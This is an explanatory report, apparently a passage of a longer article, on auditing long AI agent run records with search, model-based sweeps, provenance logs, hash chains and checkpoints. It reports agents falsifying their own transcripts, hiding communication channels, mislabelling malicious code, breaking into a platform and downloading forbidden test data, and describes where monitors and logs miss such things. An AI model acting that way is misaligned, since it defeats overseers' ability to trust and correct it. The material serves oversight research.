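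Without the calls on pieces (fifth row), the program had to classify Oolong's items by keywords, and its score fell below that of a single prompt. The calls made little difference on CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, where OpenCode also did as well as the recursive method. Searching files seems to be enough when the answer is in a few places, but when a question depends on nearly every line, a model needs to read each line.

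When calls on pieces of the input could launch further calls, GPT-5's score on Oolong-Pairs rose from 58.0 to 76.0 with three levels. But the Oolong score of Qwen3-Coder, an open model, fell from 48.0 with one level to 26.0 with two. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to syntax errors, which spread when every level writes its own code. Costs vary widely from run to run. The median run was cheaper than putting the whole input in one prompt, but a few runs in which the model had trouble finding an answer raised the average.

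### A partial replication

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated two of the tests with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, using 20 questions for each condition. In the first test, the model must find one planted number.

| Model and task | Single prompt | Recursive, one level | Recursive, two levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek v3.2, planted number | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| Kimi K2, planted number | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
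| DeepSeek v3.2, Oolong | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2, Oolong | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

According to the appendix of Wang's paper, DeepSeek found the answers in the single-prompt run but scored 0.0 because it wrote long explanations instead of using the required format. Wang nevertheless takes its rise to 42.1 as confirmation that the recursive method helps. Some of Kimi's losses under the recursive method are also due to format, because it often returned lines of Python instead of an answer.

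The inputs were also much shorter than in the original test, between about 1,000 and 65,000 tokens. One printed answer counts four items with one label and three with another, so some inputs were probably near the low end. The original advantage appeared only beyond about 16,000 tokens, so these results don't contradict it, but they suggest that the method is a poor choice for short inputs. The method was also slow. DeepSeek took 89.3 seconds to find the planted number with it, compared with 3.6 seconds with a single prompt.

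A model that can access the record only through code can answer from general knowledge without checking the record, which would be especially worrying in an audit. When asked for the "magic numbers" in a text, DeepSeek with two levels answered 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126. These are the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which it had learned in training, but the text contained a different magic number. An auditing model might likewise describe how researchers normally split their data instead of how this agent did.

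### When to search and when to read

Keyword search helped GPT-5 most on BrowseComp-Plus, where the relevant text is a small part of an input too long to read. On Oolong, where the answer depends on nearly every line, GPT-5 scored 38.0 as an agent with BM25 keyword search and 44.0 with a single prompt. The agent could also run code and had the input in its prompt, so these scores don't cleanly compare searching with reading.

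Zhang and colleagues also compared searching once with searching repeatedly, on 20 of the BrowseComp-Plus questions. When GPT-5 received only the results of one BM25 search made in advance, its accuracy fell as the collection grew. Its accuracy held up reasonably well beyond 100 documents when it could search again after reading the results. One search often can't find the second document in a chain, because the words to search for are in the first.

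hamel.dev's *How to Improve Search Agents* reports that the quality of the search tool limits accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus more than the choice of model does. It also reports that correct runs took far fewer rounds of searching than runs that never reached an answer. Harder questions probably need more rounds, so this doesn't mean an auditor should stop early, but an unusually long search is a reason to distrust the result.

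Whether an auditor should search the record or go through all of it depends mainly on the question. Searching works well for checking a specific claim that names a file, a score or a setting. Counting all the experiments in a run, or looking for unknown problems, requires going through the whole record, either in one prompt or in a loop. A 40-million-token record from a thousand subagents is too long for one prompt, but searching it can at least show the auditor where to start reading.

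### Questions that nobody asks

In one example from Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a search worked well because GPT-5 could guess which words to look for. The question was about a beauty pageant at a festival named after a vegetable stew, and it described the stew without naming it. GPT-5 searched 8.3 million tokens for "dinengdeng" and "pinakbet", two Filipino dishes that fit the description, along with likely places and words such as "festival". It found the right article and the winner's name for about eight cents.

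GPT-5 could guess the names of Filipino dishes because its training data covered them. When an agent has called its data file all_rows.csv, an auditor has to find that name in the record first, because no model could guess it.

Two shortcuts in the same search would be risky in an audit. The code kept only the first five matches for each keyword, so it would leave out nearly all the mentions of "test" in a log that had hundreds. GPT-5 also double-checked the answer by rereading the same article instead of looking for one that contradicted it.

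In an invented run, an auditor who searches for "held-out" finds a log line giving 91% accuracy on the test file. The line is accurate and seems to support the report, so it would be natural to stop there. It would be better to search for evidence that could prove the claim wrong, such as other places where the test rows appear.

Searching works worst for faults the auditor has never thought of, because there is nothing to search for. Reading a sample of transcripts can help find them. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends reading some transcripts directly, chosen at random or because something about them is odd, such as a success in suspiciously few steps. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) advises starting with a general question, reading transcripts, and gradually narrowing the question to specific conditions. The auditor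 should then test these conditions on logs set aside for the purpose and have people review the results.

Sampling finds habits much more easily than single events. A random 5% sample of the invented run contains 60 steps. If the agent had a bad habit that appeared in one step out of 20, the sample would include an example about 95% of the time. The sample would include step 40 only 5% of the time, and all three steps of the leak about once in 8,000 tries.

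A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence that something didn't happen. If the auditor searches for "overlap" to check whether the agent ever compared the training and test rows, and gets no results, the agent may never have made the comparison, or it may have used code that doesn't contain the word. A program that asks a model about every step gives a more trustworthy answer. If the model wrongly reported a comparison in 1% of steps, the auditor would have about 12 steps to check by hand. If none of them contained a comparison, the remaining risk would be that the model had missed a real one elsewhere.

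### Docent

Auditors often have thousands of transcripts to search. Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce, is designed to find and group behaviors across such collections. In an early demonstration, it revealed that agents on a cybersecurity benchmark were trying to use software packages missing from their environment. Adding the packages raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%, which confirmed that their absence had lowered the scores.

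Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes how the tool works now. A coding agent writes a short program with two kinds of steps. Query steps select transcripts by recorded facts, such as the model, task or score. Reading steps then make one model call per selected transcript, using a written rubric for what to look for. A further call can read all the answers together and group them, for example by cause of failure. This replaces an older workflow of searching and clustering, which Transluce's *Search and clustering* no longer recommends as the main way to use the tool.

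The steps are fixed because coding agents make subtle mistakes when they analyze logs freely. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) mentions misread data and unrepresentative examples, neither of which is visible in the final answer. A person can inspect each step of a plan before it runs, and the model cites specific passages for its claims. In Transluce's example, a query picks 200 successful runs on a software benchmark, and GPT-5.5 reads each one for signs of cheating.

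The query selects which transcripts the model reads, but the model normally gets each one in full. For the invented run, it would have to read all 600,000 tokens, with all the weaknesses of whole-record reading. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, a similar tool, can also search for fixed patterns and split transcripts that don't fit in the context window. It lets users compare its results with human labels.

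A test of either tool should also cover transcripts the tool didn't flag. Checking only the flagged ones measures precision but not recall, so it doesn't show how many problems the tool missed. Measuring recall takes far more work, because somebody has to read long transcripts in which the tool found nothing.

### How METR read 1,300 transcripts

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a far larger record. Three investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and six days on OpenAI's premises. They used about $400,000 of free API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript.

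GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, in three stages:

1. For each behavior of interest, the model went through every context window in the collection. It listed the most relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
2. An analysis agent running on the same model read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the others. It searched the surrounding transcripts, sometimes had a subagent read one in full, and wrote a report.
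3. The investigators read the reports and checked selected passages themselves, along with some chosen at random.

They ran 12 of these sweeps over the full collection. They used pattern searches instead for anything with a fixed form, such as the moment an agent first reached a shared message board.

The procedure worked very well when the investigators knew exactly what they were looking for. To check whether their collection was complete, they picked 100 random messages and had an analysis agent search for the action that wrote each one. The agent found 93, and for several of the others the relevant part of the transcript was missing.

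The sweeps were less reliable because they depended on what the investigators had thought to ask. An early sweep for deception missed that some agents had falsified the outputs recorded in their own transcripts. After follow-up work found a few examples, a sweep specifically for tampering led to 96 transcripts with clear evidence of it, but still missed several cases the investigators already knew about. A sweep for attempts to delete messages revealed a communication channel that the sweep for such channels had missed.

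Results also depended on how strictly the model applied the question. One sweep found that at least 20% of agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and counted some related behavior. The investigators also asked an agent to look for anything interesting. It found some good examples, but many of its claims didn't hold up.

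The analysis agents made mistakes that took a while to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. For example, it described an agent's malicious code submission without making clear that the submission's harmless-sounding label was deceptive.

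METR believes that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that nobody could have read so much in six days without AI. The analysis agents wrote more than a thousand pages, and the investigators didn't have time to read much of the final output from three of the 12 sweeps.

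## Recording a run so that it can be audited

An auditor can read or search only what the logging software saved, which somebody chose before the run began. Some default logs save very little. According to NVIDIA's *Agent Tracing*, the company's Dynamo software for running language models records the name and ID of each tool call but never its arguments. In the invented run, such a log would show that the agent called a file-writing tool at step 40, but not which file it wrote. OpenAI's *Tracing* describes fuller logs, which are on by default and show each step's recorded inputs, outputs, duration and status.

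A fuller log gives the auditor the text of all three important steps, but the auditor still has to connect them. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) calls such logs necessary but not sufficient. It argues that research agents should also record which earlier files each file came from and what evidence supports each claim. These recorded links are called provenance, and no standard format for them exists yet. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which describes an open-source research assistant, cites a survey that found no shared scheme for what an agent run should record.

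### Checkpoints and commits

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system designed to be audited. Its main model, the director, tests one hypothesis at a time by sending queries to other agents, which run code or search the web. The queries about one hypothesis make up a round.

The system saves a checkpoint for every query, filed by round. Each checkpoint holds the director's conversation, the intermediate results, the report so far and the settings, along with a human-readable version. For each round, the system also saves the log and, where there was a choice, the candidate hypotheses, so an auditor can see which ideas it dropped and which one it pursued.

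The coding agent's working folder is tracked with Git, which stores successive versions of files. Each commit, or saved set of changes, has a message naming the round and query. The checkpoint shows what the agents were reasoning about at a given point, and the commit shows which files existed then.

Commits would help if the agent in the invented run later saved a clean file over all_rows.csv without retraining the classifier. The version committed around step 310 would still contain all 2,000 test rows. But if the agent wrote a file and replaced it between two commits, the first version would be gone.

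### Identifiers and fingerprints

A record also needs identifiers that stay the same when file names change. A sample log entry from NVIDIA has one ID for the whole session, one for the agent's trajectory and one for the trajectory of the agent that started it. In a run with a thousand subagents, an auditor could use these IDs to trace which agent handed work to which.

The software can compute a fingerprint from a file's contents with a hash function such as SHA-256. Identical files always have the same fingerprint, and in practice different files never do. If the agent copied all_rows.csv to train_v2.csv, both files would have the same fingerprint, and the auditor could trace the data from step 310 back to step 40 without knowing the old name. If the agent changes even one character in the copy, the fingerprints no longer match, and the record needs an explicit link showing that one file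 was made from the other.

The software can get such links by asking the agent to declare them or by watching what happens. *K-Dense BYOK* relies on watching, which can catch files that the agent forgets to mention or that a script writes without printing anything. Comparing the folder before and after a step shows which files the step wrote, but not which it read, since reading leaves a file unchanged. Other tools detect both by tracing the files that a program opens.

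Watching has limits too, and K-Dense BYOK's recorder reports when it reaches them:

| Limit | What the recorder does beyond it |
| --- | --- |
| 20,000 files per comparison | marks the step as too large to compare fully |
| 512 MB per file | keeps the size and time stamp, and marks the file as not fingerprinted |
| 200 file links per step | drops the extra links and reports how many |
| 4 KB of tool arguments per step | keeps a shortened preview |

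If one step wrote 500 files but the log recorded only 200 links, a notice that 300 links were missing could keep the auditor from mistaking the 200 for the full list.

Fingerprints can also protect the log itself. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry depends on the one before:

h_i = H(x_i, h_{i−1}),

where x_i is entry i and H is the hash function. Editing the entry for step 40 would change its fingerprint and all 1,160 after it. Somebody who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the latest fingerprint should also be stored somewhere the agent can't reach. And a chain shows only that nobody has changed an entry since it was logged. It would not expose an output that the agent had falsified beforehand.

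### Links from claims to outputs

An agent can link a report to its data as it writes. If a program inserts the accuracy from the metrics file into the text, the agent can't mistype it. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by research agents, notes that some agents already insert computed values this way.

The largest test of claim links so far comes from a project led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, summarized in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026). For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote studies and reviewed one another's work. They kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. Agents audited headline findings by recomputing them from the saved files, and reproduced every claim they tested.

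But a number can match its source and still be misleading. One agent withdrew its study after finding that benchmark answers had leaked into it. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant. A ledger could have traced the 91.7% to a real output file without revealing the leak. The agents also misinterpreted results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported null results, they treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was none.

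Auditors have to link their claims to evidence as well. In *EAIR* (2026), which studies teams of agents doing office work, an auditing agent cites parts of the record to support its findings. With a full "evidence contract", 98.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's citations could be resolved, compared with 48.3% without it. Two other models scored 97.6% and 95.9% with the contract, so the choice of model mattered much less than the contract did. A person can check a citation that resolves, though it may still fail to support the finding.

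### State tables compiled from events

An auditor may also want a running table of facts, such as every data file with its row count and the steps that used it. The program in the section on searching built a table like this after the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Parsing the Stream*, build one while the agent is still working. Their "live trace model" has four layers:

1. A ledger stores every event in order and never changes old entries.
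2. A program reads each event once and updates a table of files, tools, costs and facts found in tool results.
3. Short digests describe each turn. If a later event shows that a digest was wrong, the software adds a corrected version and marks the old one as superseded.
4. The software compiles the table into short views, one for a human observer and another for the agent.

The second layer uses ordinary code, apart from an optional language model that extracts facts from prose. Parsing is therefore fast, taking 0.4 seconds for 104 MB of transcripts.

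Pakhomov and Nijkamp list eleven requirements for such a table, each prompted by a failure during development. Several of these requirements would matter in the invented run. One early version kept only the newest value for each item, which would erase the 12,000-row count once the agent saved a clean file under the same name. Another version merged equal values from different files. A third silently showed only the last 40 of about 61 facts, and in the invented run the fact from step 40 would be among the first to be dropped.

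When a large language model was used to extract facts, its safety filter refused about 37 of 85 batches of harmless machine output, and in one case the model invented a value. The fix for the invented value was to check that each extracted fact appeared word for word in the source, but this check can't catch facts the model left out.

The table helps only with the questions it was designed for. In one experiment, an agent had to read 120 files in sequence and add up a number from each. It succeeded in 30 of 30 runs with a compiled view that included the running total, and in 8 of 30 with its full history. Telling the agent to keep its own running note also worked in all 30 runs and cost less. The stored total was useless when the task changed to alternately adding and subtracting the numbers. On that task, with 60 files, the agent succeeded in 3 of 10 runs with the view and 6 of 10 with its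 full history.

### COMPREHEND

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also made a benchmark, COMPREHEND, to test how well a reader can follow a run from different versions of its record. The reader has to identify the user's latest request, the number of turns, the most-used tool, the files touched, the last error and any unfinished tool calls, and a program grades the answers.

The comparison used 12 of the researchers' own work sessions, totaling 112 MB. A model read the end of the raw transcript, a flat log that condensed the whole run, or the compiled view. For the first two, it could read at most 100,000 characters per session. The table gives results for Claude Sonnet 5, with tokens totaled over the 12 sessions.

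| What the model read | Accuracy | Score on "files touched" | Input tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of raw transcript | 0.48 | 0.13 | 779,000 |
| Flat log | about 0.62 | 0.71 | 479,000 |
| Compiled view | 0.87 | 1.00 | 57,000 |

Using the view instead of the raw transcript gave much more accurate results with about 14 times fewer tokens, and cut the cost from $2.37 to $0.42. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scored 0.85 with the view for $0.08, so improving the record helped more than using a better model.

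The accuracy comparison is unfair to the raw condition, though, because the model saw less than 1% of the median session, which was about 11 MB. The whole session would have been about 6 million tokens, too long for any model Pakhomov and Nijkamp had. A fairer comparison would use an agent that can search the full transcript, which they didn't test.

The questions also ask for facts that the view displays by name. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that a program could answer all six from the table without a model. They think the savings in tokens and cost are the result most likely to generalize, and only where the table covers what the reader wants to know. For the invented run, a view that listed the files touched but not their row counts would score well on COMPREHEND but would not help an auditor find the leak.

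### What each kind of record adds

The table shows how each way of recording would help with the invented run.

| Record | What it preserves | What the auditor still has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checkpoints by round and query | The settings and results at each stage | Find the stages that matter |
| Commits tied to queries | The training file as it was at step 310 | Think of opening that version |
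| File fingerprints | The match between the files at steps 40 and 310, even after renaming | Find out what the file contains |
| Links from claims to outputs | A path from the 91% to the saved model and its training file | Check the training file for test rows |
| State table | The file's row count, the step that wrote it and the step that trained on it | Notice that 12,000 rows is 2,000 too many |

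Claim links and commits would work best together. The links lead from the score to the training and test files, and the commits preserve both files as they were. The auditor could then check them for shared rows even without having noticed anything odd about step 40. A contract could have required the same check before training.

### DiscoveryAgent's audit test

Queen and colleagues tested whether a better-organized record makes false claims easier to catch. They gave the same task, classifying stars whose brightness varies, to DiscoveryAgent, to another AI research system called Kosmos, and to a general coding agent that received repeated prompts to continue. They then took 50 claims from each system's final report.

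They then made five test sets for each system, corrupting a different random selection of 25 claims in each. Claude models corrupted the claims in eight ways, such as changing a number or sample size, exaggerating an effect, removing a warning, or describing a validation procedure that never took place.

Three OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Sol, GPT-5.6-Terra and GPT-5.6-Luna, acted as auditors, using the same software and reasoning effort throughout. They had no internet access and labeled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. A corrupted claim counted as caught only if the auditor labeled it "misrepresented".

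With DiscoveryAgent's record, Sol reached an F1 of 0.965, or roughly two mistakes per 50 claims, and Terra and Luna scored almost as high. Sol scored lower on the other two systems' records, and Terra and Luna scored lower still. A well-organized record may therefore matter most to someone using a cheaper auditor.

When Sol received only the reports, its F1 fell to 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent. An auditor that flagged all 50 claims would have an F1 of 0.667, so Sol probably flagged few claims. Flagging few claims is reasonable without evidence, but it makes the improvement to 0.965 look larger than it would against a less cautious baseline.

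The errors that Sol missed show how a record can contain the right evidence and still mislead:

- In Kosmos's record, a corrupted claim raised the share of stars with data in one color band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only 3 of 6 audits caught it, because the dataset summary pointed to another output for the true value.
- Another claim lowered the rate at which Kosmos's classifier confused two rare types of star from 43% to 34%. The correct figure was in a notebook's output but not in the main results table, and 5 of 9 audits found it.
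- In the coding agent's record, several summaries mixed scores from different versions of a model. As a result, 2 of 9 audits missed inflated scores for rare types.
- All three audits of another coding-agent claim missed the removal of a warning. The agent had used the same validation data to choose a model and to evaluate it, which tends to make the score too high. The evidence was in the record, but scattered over separate experiments.

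The last miss is the most similar to the invented run, because catching it also required the auditor to combine facts from several places. Most of the other corruptions can be caught with a single passage from the record. For example, an auditor can catch a misreported number by comparing the report with the results file. In the invented run, the report and the log would both give 91%, so comparing them would not reveal the problem.

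The test also doesn't show how much of DiscoveryAgent's advantage came from its structure. The three systems did different experiments, wrote different reports and left different amounts of material. Kosmos supplied 50 bundles of notebooks, transcripts and other files, while the coding agent left one large folder. Queen and colleagues had other models rate the difficulty of the corruptions, and DiscoveryAgent's advantage remained among claims of similar difficulty, but this comparison doesn't account for the other differences between the systems.

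A cleaner test would give one auditor the organized record of a single run and another auditor the same files in a flat folder. Queen and colleagues didn't do this, and they cite cost as the reason for not testing the system's components separately. They also built the system that won, so an independent replication would be useful.

### The human study

In a second experiment, eight machine-learning researchers reviewed a paper about an earlier DiscoveryAgent run, which predicted how mutations affect proteins. Language models proposed 75 errors to insert. Queen and colleagues kept 36 after removing duplicates and errors that would be easy or nearly impossible to find. Each reviewer had one hour.

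Four reviewers received the paper and the code. The other four also received the checkpoints and an audit agent, a language model that could search and read the record but not change it.

| Average per reviewer | Paper and code | With checkpoints and audit agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Inserted errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The paper's abstract describes this as 14 times more errors. The four reviewers in the first group found one inserted error between them, so a second would have halved the ratio. The absolute difference is still large for such small groups, but reviewers with the audit agent found only about a tenth of the 36 errors.

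Queen and colleagues barred the first group from using any AI tools. The result therefore combines the benefit of the checkpoints with the benefit of having AI help at all, which is probably large with a one-hour time limit. A third group with an ordinary coding agent and no checkpoints would have separated the two benefits.

Of the 33 problems that the audit group reported, 14 matched an inserted error. The other 19 could have been mistakes by the reviewers or real flaws in the paper. The audit agent was sometimes wrong. In one session, it reported a numerical error but withdrew the claim after the reviewer pointed to evidence in a figure.

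### Errors that nobody had inserted

Some of the best evidence for keeping checkpoints comes from faults in DiscoveryAgent's own research. In the protein project, the system downloaded the held-out test data despite an instruction to avoid it. An audit agent found that the system was using stored predictions, traced them to the download and identified the round in which it happened.

Queen and colleagues then restored the checkpoint from the end of round 5 and continued from round 6 with stricter controls, including blocked web addresses. Later audits found no further access to the test data. If the record had shown only that a leak occurred, and not when, they might have had to discard the first five rounds as well.

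In a genetics project, an audit agent found that the system had identified related genes by the first letters of their names, treating every gene beginning with "CD" as part of one family. This error undermined that round's conclusion. The agent could detect it because the code was saved. A report that said only "we grouped related genes" would not have shown it.

These cases show that audits of a well-kept record can find serious, unplanned errors. They don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many errors the audits missed.

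### What structure cannot repair

Organizing records better doesn't help if the software never logged the event. A 4 KB limit on tool arguments could cut off the line of a script that loads the training file. A script could also train forty models in memory and save only the best, and neither commits nor file links would show the other thirty-nine. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) adds that a missing record makes a claim unverifiable but doesn't prove it false. An auditor should therefore report missing evidence separately from contradictory evidence.

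Gaps can also cause false alarms. In one of *EAIR*'s workflows, every auditing model reported problems in runs that were supposed to be clean. The paper attributes this to provenance the workflow had lost.

A well-organized record may still consist largely of the audited agent's own summaries. DiscoveryAgent's coding agent sends the director a short summary instead of the full list of its actions. The director's conversation, the round's report and the system's long-term memory all build on that summary. If the coding agent writes that the data split was checked, the claim can appear in several linked files without independent support from any of them, so the committed code and data are better evidence.

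An auditor can sometimes test a claim without the log. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes audits that examine a trained model for signs that it learned from a particular dataset. For the invented run, an auditor could compare the classifier's accuracy on the 2,000 test rows with its accuracy on new examples of the same kind. A large gap would suggest a leak even if the agent had deleted all_rows.csv. This works only if the auditor already suspects a particular dataset, and it doesn't show which step caused the leak.

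Links can also be wrong. *Beyond fabrication* studies misattributed numbers, which are real results attached to the wrong claim. If the agent in the invented run had trained two classifiers, the report could give one classifier's score as the other's. A program that checked only whether 91% appeared somewhere in the results files would miss the error. It would also have to check that the linked result is for the model, dataset and measure described in the report's sentence.
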